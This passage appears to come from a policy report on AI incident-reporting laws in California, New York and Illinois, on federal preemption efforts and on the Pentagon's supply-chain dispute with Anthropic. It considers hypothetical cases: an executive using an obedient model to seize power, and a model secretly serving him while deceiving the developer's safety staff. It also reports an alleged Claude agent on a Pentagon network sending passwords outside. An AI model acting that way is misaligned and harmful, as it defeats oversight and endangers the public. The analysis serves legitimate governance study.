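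An employee who knew that the state had ignored a report could go to the Attorney General. He is elected separately from the Governor, whose office includes Cal OES, so an understanding with one would not automatically bind the other. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they work on the risk of critical incidents and have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But a company that filed an honest report has not broken the reporting rule, even if the state ignored the report. The employee would usually have to rely on the second ground, which is subject to the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. Newsom's panel recommended extending the existing protections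 to contractors and former employees.

No public evidence shows that California officials have buried a report. Bonta is suing OpenAI, and Newsom has endorsed tougher rules. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom accuses President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". But both men were responding to events that companies had already made public, so their response is weak evidence of how the state would treat a report that only it had seen.

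### Seizures of power and federal work

SB 53 would not require a developer to report most attempts by its leaders to seize power. Suppose the chief executive in the earlier example, whose model can break into almost any phone, uses it to read politicians' messages and blackmail them. He may gain control over a government without killing anyone or destroying any property. Even if 50 people died, the plot might not count as a catastrophic risk, because the model is acting under his oversight and, since it obeys him, does not seem to be evading control.

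A plot could still qualify if it used the model to help make a biological weapon. It could also qualify if thousands of agents carried out cyberattacks on a general order from the executive, since a court might not consider his supervision meaningful. The "frontier developer" is normally the company, not the man who runs it, so a model that secretly served him while hiding its work from the company's safety staff might be deceiving the developer under the law. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and the company he runs would have to file the report.

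The internal-use summaries would not fill this gap, because they also cover only catastrophic risk. A developer could send one every three months without saying who had access to its strongest model or what they used it for.

If the federal government were using the model, the developer would have further grounds for not reporting. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government," so a lawful military operation in which a model contributed to more than 50 deaths would not count. The exclusion would not cover an illegal operation, such as using the model to keep a defeated president in office. But the developer would have to decide that its own customer was breaking the law, and government lawyers would probably tell it that the operation was legal.

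SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The wording suggests that a developer could not avoid its duties merely because reporting would be awkward for the federal body. But if the contract barred the developer from telling anyone about a particular system, the developer could argue that it had no duty to tell California about an incident involving that system, even if the incident met every part of the definition.

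## State reporting laws and the federal effort to override them

From 1 January 2027, a year after California, New York and Illinois will require frontier developers to report serious incidents. State officials do not work for the President, so a White House friendly with a developer cannot order them to ignore a report, but it can try to get rid of the state laws. The Trump administration has been trying to do this since December 2025 through lawsuits, threats to withhold money and calls for federal law to override state law (preemption).

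### What New York and Illinois require

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 in July. Like California's law, both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Illinois closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An incident like the Hugging Face breach, which California officials did not consider reportable, might therefore not be reportable in New York or Illinois either.

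| | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the most urgent incidents |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

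The two laws differ most in who receives the reports. New York's original bill would have let the Attorney General, whom voters elect, read developers' unredacted safety plans. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version instead sends reports to the new office, which is part of a department under the Governor. In Illinois, the separately elected Attorney General gets a copy of each incident report, so a governor who wanted to hide one would need the Attorney General's help. But according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the summaries of internal use go only to the emergency agency.

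Only the Attorney General can enforce either law. If he or she chose not to act, no private citizen could sue under it.

New York has done more to build expertise. A new $55 million centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help the state office review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The office can also write its own rules. Illinois relies on its audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says has no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor will check whether a developer complies with the law, including the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring outside evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026),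 a repost of an Axios story.

Neither state has solved the problem of developers withholding reports. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

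An executive order cannot repeal or suspend a state statute on its own. The Constitution puts federal law above conflicting state law, but a policy announced by the President can override a state law only if it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. The President can still instruct federal officials to sue a state, to write rules where Congress has let them, or to withhold money where Congress has made it conditional.

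Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The AI Litigation Task Force is separate from the department's November 2026 task force on AI misuse, which Dille (2026) describes in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

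The first court case began on 9 April 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions about jobs, housing and the like that disadvantage people because of race, sex or similar traits. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. By July Colorado had repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

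The department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier reporting laws, and its argument against Colorado's law would not help it much if it did. It claimed that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promoted diversity, but a duty to report a loss of control has nothing to do with race or sex. xAI's arguments against the Colorado law would apply more easily to the reporting laws. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, the company said that Colorado's disclosure requirements compelled it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the state was regulating conduct beyond its borders.

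Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) develop the second argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies. They argue that the Constitution prevents states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that set housing standards for pigs whose pork is sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A state could also reply that a few reports a year are a light burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

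Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act later the same month, despite the threat to broadband money. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

### The bills in Congress

Congress can override state laws but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

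Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more limited override in June 2026. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would stop states for three years from specifically regulating how developers build models, but would still let states regulate how people use those models. They later split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to the House on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

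The federal rules in the draft were tougher than the state laws in some ways. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so the fine for a single violation could exceed New York's maximum by the fourth day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, would oversee the system with $100 million a year.

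The federal draft gave developers more time to report incidents than New York and Illinois do, and the same deadlines as California. But according to Tech Times, the reports would go to both federal and state regulators, so states might still learn about incidents even if they lost their own rules.

Even without preemption, a federal rule could replace some state reporting. All three state laws let developers meet certain duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Depending on how a state applied this provision, a developer might be able to report only to the federal government.

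The November 2026 elections made complete preemption much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico has since reported that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to preempt only weaker state laws and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Under this version, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois its audit requirement if the federal rules were less strict.

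The Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and to override a veto the Democrats would need another 31 representatives and 11 senators. But from January, a bill to abolish the state laws would need Democratic votes in both chambers.

### One national standard or a second pair of eyes

Supporters of a national standard point to more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, a figure that Ya Libnan gives for September. Companies would have to track them all, and a law passed in California or New York can change a product for people in other states who had no vote on it. Representative Erin Houchin, who backs the June draft, said a patchwork of fifty laws could make America fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

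The case for federal expertise is stronger for dangerous capabilities. Judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialists and sometimes classified information. CAISI already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If it learned of a new way to attack power stations, it could bring in the military and intelligence agencies at once, whereas an emergency office in Illinois would have to pass the report to Washington first. Each extra office that holds a report also gives spies another place to steal it from. Governors acknowledge that the federal government has broader powers over AI, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

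Defenders of state laws answer that critics exaggerate how much the laws differ. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, reviewed state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that could serve as a template for a federal law. A developer could usually write one incident report within 72 hours and send it to all three states.

Supporters of state reporting laws also have an argument that would hold even if the federal government had more expertise. CAISI answers to the President through the Commerce Department. If the developer were an ally of the President, he could tell Commerce to drop the matter, and under complete preemption there might be no official outside his control who had the report. A governor from the other party would gain by exposing the matter. The President cannot dismiss a state attorney general, order one to drop a lawsuit,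 or pardon anyone for a state crime.

The Commerce Department's treatment of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, gave critics a reason to doubt the department's independence. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The sequence shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a federal inquiry moved for legal or political reasons, though it does not prove that Nvidia influenced anyone.

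Political rivalry also has a drawback, since a governor who wants to be president might exaggerate an incident to embarrass the White House. This risk is a reason to publish more of the evidence, but only a weak reason to let no one except the President's officials see it.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by setting one definition and one deadline while still requiring developers to send each report to several states as well as to CAISI. Companies would face a single standard, and the President could not suppress a report by controlling one department. For this to restrain a developer, the states would also need to keep some power to sue.

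### California's plan to go beyond reports

California may soon do more than receive reports. The recommendations that Newsom's panel published on 18 November would let the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as at release, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California. CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This disclosure could alert officials to a fast-moving internal project before anything went wrong.

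The panel also wants California to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, which now choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them.

The proposed shutdown power would apply only if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators would have a little over two weeks after they return to pass the bill.

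Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". The plan's testing during training and limits on self-improvement both regulate how developers build models, so the June draft would probably have blocked them for three years. Trahan's reported rewrite would allow them wherever they were stricter than the federal rules.

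### What a state cannot see or stop

State officials can read classified material only if the federal government clears them and decides to share it. If an intelligence agency were using a developer's model in a secret programme, California officials might not know enough to ask about it, and the developer's employees could go to prison for answering.

States also cannot control what the federal government does with a model, because a constitutional doctrine dating from 1819 bars them from regulating federal operations. Suppose the White House obtained the phone-breaking model from the earlier example and used it to read opponents' messages. The developer would probably have nothing to report under state law, since the New York and Illinois laws use much the same definitions as California's. Even if the developer did report, no governor could order the White House to stop. If California used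 its proposed shutdown power on a model that the military relied on, the federal government would almost certainly sue and have a good chance of winning.

A state can still put pressure on a developer by suing it. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that on 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe. Such lawsuits don't depend on an incident report or federal approval. They could make a developer more hesitant to help a President break the law, provided that someone in state government found out.

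States also have their own reasons to regulate developers lightly. California is home to some of the largest AI companies, and Ya Libnan describes it as "largely aligned" with the labs it regulates. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September, and his position on a kill switch matched what the labs were already working toward. Their support may mean only that the rules are sensible, but it could also mean that the rules require little of them. The state is also a customer, since Newsom issued an order in March 2026 that expanded the use of AI in government services (Governor of California, 2026). His panel would fund a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. New York and Illinois have fewer developers' headquarters to lose, so they may find it easier to be strict.

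## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its AI models. Anthropic refused, and within a week the government had declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. No notification duty applied, but the Pentagon was hearing a developer's warnings about its models while also buying them and holding the power to punish the developer.

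### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The fullest account of the relationship is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security agencies used a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

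These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Claude Gov scored each request for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic would probably not have known if an agency had used the model to watch Americans, so even a law requiring it to report such misuse might have produced no reports.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI services contracts.

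Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who later had a role in the White House's demand for incident reports. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake would cause. The company also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

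The government answered that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law. Hegseth wrote that the country's forces must not depend on "unelected tech executives". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit, which could be disastrous during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

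If Parnell was right, the limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and the dispute was mostly about who would settle doubtful cases. The department's lawyers would normally decide what was lawful under "all lawful uses", at least until a court or Congress heard about it. Anthropic's terms would give a say to a company that nobody had elected. The government's argument is strong for battlefield decisions, where commanders need certainty and answer to elected leaders, but weaker for surveillance of Americans, because voters cannot hold anyone to account for a programme they do not know about.

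### From ultimatum to designation

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits, whereas Biden had used the Act to demand information from AI developers.

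Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying his company could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

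Michael then signed off on a four-page risk memo, dated 2 March, as the formal justification, and Hegseth made the designation official on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The law on supply-chain risk

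Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 to keep spies and saboteurs out of military computer systems. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. It does not let him stop other agencies from buying from the supplier or contractors from buying its products for unrelated work.

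The Secretary must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which other measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth handled this notification duty much as an evasive company might, sending the committees six identical notices that discussed no alternatives.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the Secretary a similar power but also covers a risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says Hegseth bypassed this law's requirement to notify a supplier and let it respond. He had invoked an urgent threat to national security.

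### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

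On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and gone beyond the 2010 law. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and accepted that the order had no basis in statute.

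The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the 2018 law did not require bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

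The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, but it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. It also assessed the technical risk differently from Lin. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply altered versions. Lin had stressed that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, so the majority's worry is reasonable, but it applies to every AI developer.

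The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not ban Claude elsewhere in government. The Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

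### Warnings to a customer

Amodei's emails contained much of what a safety report should, including what the models could not do reliably, how they failed and which uses he considered dangerous. He sent them to the responsible officials, and he and Michael exchanged arguments and draft contract language for three months. But the Pentagon was trying to buy unrestricted use of Claude, which made his warnings an obstacle.

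A government that buys an AI model still has good reason to act on warnings that the model is unreliable. A weapon that misidentifies its targets can kill the government's own troops, and the Pentagon tests each Claude model before approving it for use. The government has less reason to act on warnings that a model could harm other people, including its citizens. If Claude gathered too much information about Americans, the agency using it might see that as an advantage.

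Telling officials about a dangerous capability can even make them want to use it. Before anyone outside Anthropic could use Mythos, its model capable of hacking, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around the same time. The agencies had a good defensive reason to be interested, since Mythos could find flaws in government software before an attacker did.

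The Pentagon already requires many defence contractors to report certain cyber incidents to it within 72 hours. In October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon network, where it ran for about two months and appeared to send passwords to an outside website. WIRED's sources said Accenture should have reported this within the 72-hour limit. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit and that it had met all its obligations, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. The Pentagon declined to comment on the state of the systems. Accenture and the Pentagon have said too little for outsiders to tell whether anyone broke the rule, and both would be embarrassed by a finding that someone had.

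### The cost of speaking up

The government used some of Anthropic's open statements and actions as evidence against the company. Michael cited its public statements and an Anthropic executive's question to a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and on past cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

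Other developers could conclude that they should avoid asking how the government uses their models and say less about what those models refuse to do. A useful safety report would need to cover both the government's uses and the models' refusals. A company that depends on government contracts has another reason not to test its models too closely.

The financial threat was also far greater than the penalty for hiding an incident. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than a thousandth of that estimated loss, so a chief executive would risk much less money by leaving something out of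 a report to Sacramento than by angering the Pentagon. The federal government can also hurt a developer in other ways, such as by imposing export controls on its models.

Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 people who work at AI companies said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI risks. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of former officials warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". These are predictions, some from groups with a commercial interest in the outcome, and they do not show that any developer has withheld a safety report out of fear of the Pentagon.

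Anthropic's conduct is evidence that a developer can resist government pressure. It kept its limits, sued the government and went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But a smaller developer might not survive several months without its government customers while waiting for a court to rule. Anthropic also kept trying to please the government. It committed substantial resources to securing critical software with Mythos and did not charge its national security customers for them. It may have done so out of concern for public safety, but it also badly needed political support in Washington.

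### Did the government single out Anthropic?

Amodei believed that the Pentagon was engaged in selective enforcement, applying a rule to Anthropic while sparing others in the same position. In an internal memo that later leaked, he wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. He dismissed as "safety theater" a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival, so his opinion of its contract is not neutral.

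OpenAI presumably accepted "any lawful use" language, because Hegseth's January order required it in every AI contract. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the same position, and the Pentagon chose a supplier that agreed to its terms, which Lin said it was free to do. OpenAI's deal would be strong evidence of selective enforcement if it instead contained the same binding limits that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

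The designation is harder to explain as a choice between suppliers, because the government identified nothing about Anthropic's technology that made it more dangerous than its competitors' models. If OpenAI's safety layer can make a model refuse a request, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about built-in restrictions would seem to apply to OpenAI too. The government's behaviour was also inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, Michael was still negotiating a contract the day after the designation, and the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had failed, according to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC.

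There are explanations other than political favouritism. Replacing software during a war takes time, which could explain the continued use. Hegseth may have made the threat as a bargaining tactic and then felt he had to carry it out. Officials may also have lost trust in a supplier that argued with them in the press during private negotiations. The government told Lin that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without going public. In November Michael gave a more practical reason on CNBC, saying that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which made it useless to Pentagon suppliers. Those restrictions are broader than the two that Lin described as the only ones still in dispute.

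Any of these reasons could justify keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but none explains why a company that sews army uniforms should have to stop using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's order required, or why agencies with no national security role had to stop using it. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and the breadth of these orders is some of the best evidence for her view. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, and the government could have had a genuine reason for that exclusion while using the wider ban to punish a critic.

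## Mythos, Fable and the path from notice to state control

While the Pentagon was trying to keep Anthropic out of military work, other federal officials were learning what the company's newest model could do. Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department had required the company to get a licence before any foreigner used its best models, and the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. Both companies had kept officials well informed. Their experience raises the worry, separate from neglect and collusion, that a developer may lose control of a valuable model by telling the government about it.

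### What officials learned about Mythos

Anthropic gave officials early briefings on Mythos Preview, though no standing federal duty required it to do so. The briefings covered the model's offensive and defensive capabilities, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. In Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), co-founder Jack Clark said "the government has to know about this stuff" and promised to brief officials on the next models too.

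*Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but that CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations testing the model. CISA, which helps defend civilian networks such as those of hospitals and power companies, therefore knew about the danger but could not use the model to look for flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was already using it.

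Officials soon took an interest in who else had Mythos. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve urged large banks to try it, Cyber Daily reports. But when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations with access, the White House objected, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials had security concerns and believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied capacity was a constraint. At this stage the White House was relying on persuasion, since the executive order was still a month away and the Commerce Department had not yet restricted any model.

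Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Some members of Congress therefore heard about Mythos directly from its developer, something Biden's confidential reporting system had not required. Anthropic announced an expansion of its access programme in June, so the White House's objection may only have delayed the expansion.

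### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to show the government their models before release. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of cyber capabilities. A model that was strong in biology or persuasion but weak at hacking would not qualify.

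A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a phrase that treats the government as one of the partners. The developer and officials then choose the other partners together. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Because the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, the period would never start for a model that a company kept for its own use.

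In the order, Trump told officials to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the government could use the 30 days of early access defensively, to look for weaknesses in systems such as electricity grids and public hospitals. He said OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" had agreed to the idea, Military Times reports.

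Trump also included a disclaimer that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. A White House official later described this as a bar on licensing, but it only prevents officials from using that section as their authority. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and a third gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. An agency that could find a licensing power in another law was still free to use it, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

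### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners for defensive work. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release.

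At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but did not describe what had prompted the letter. The letter still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

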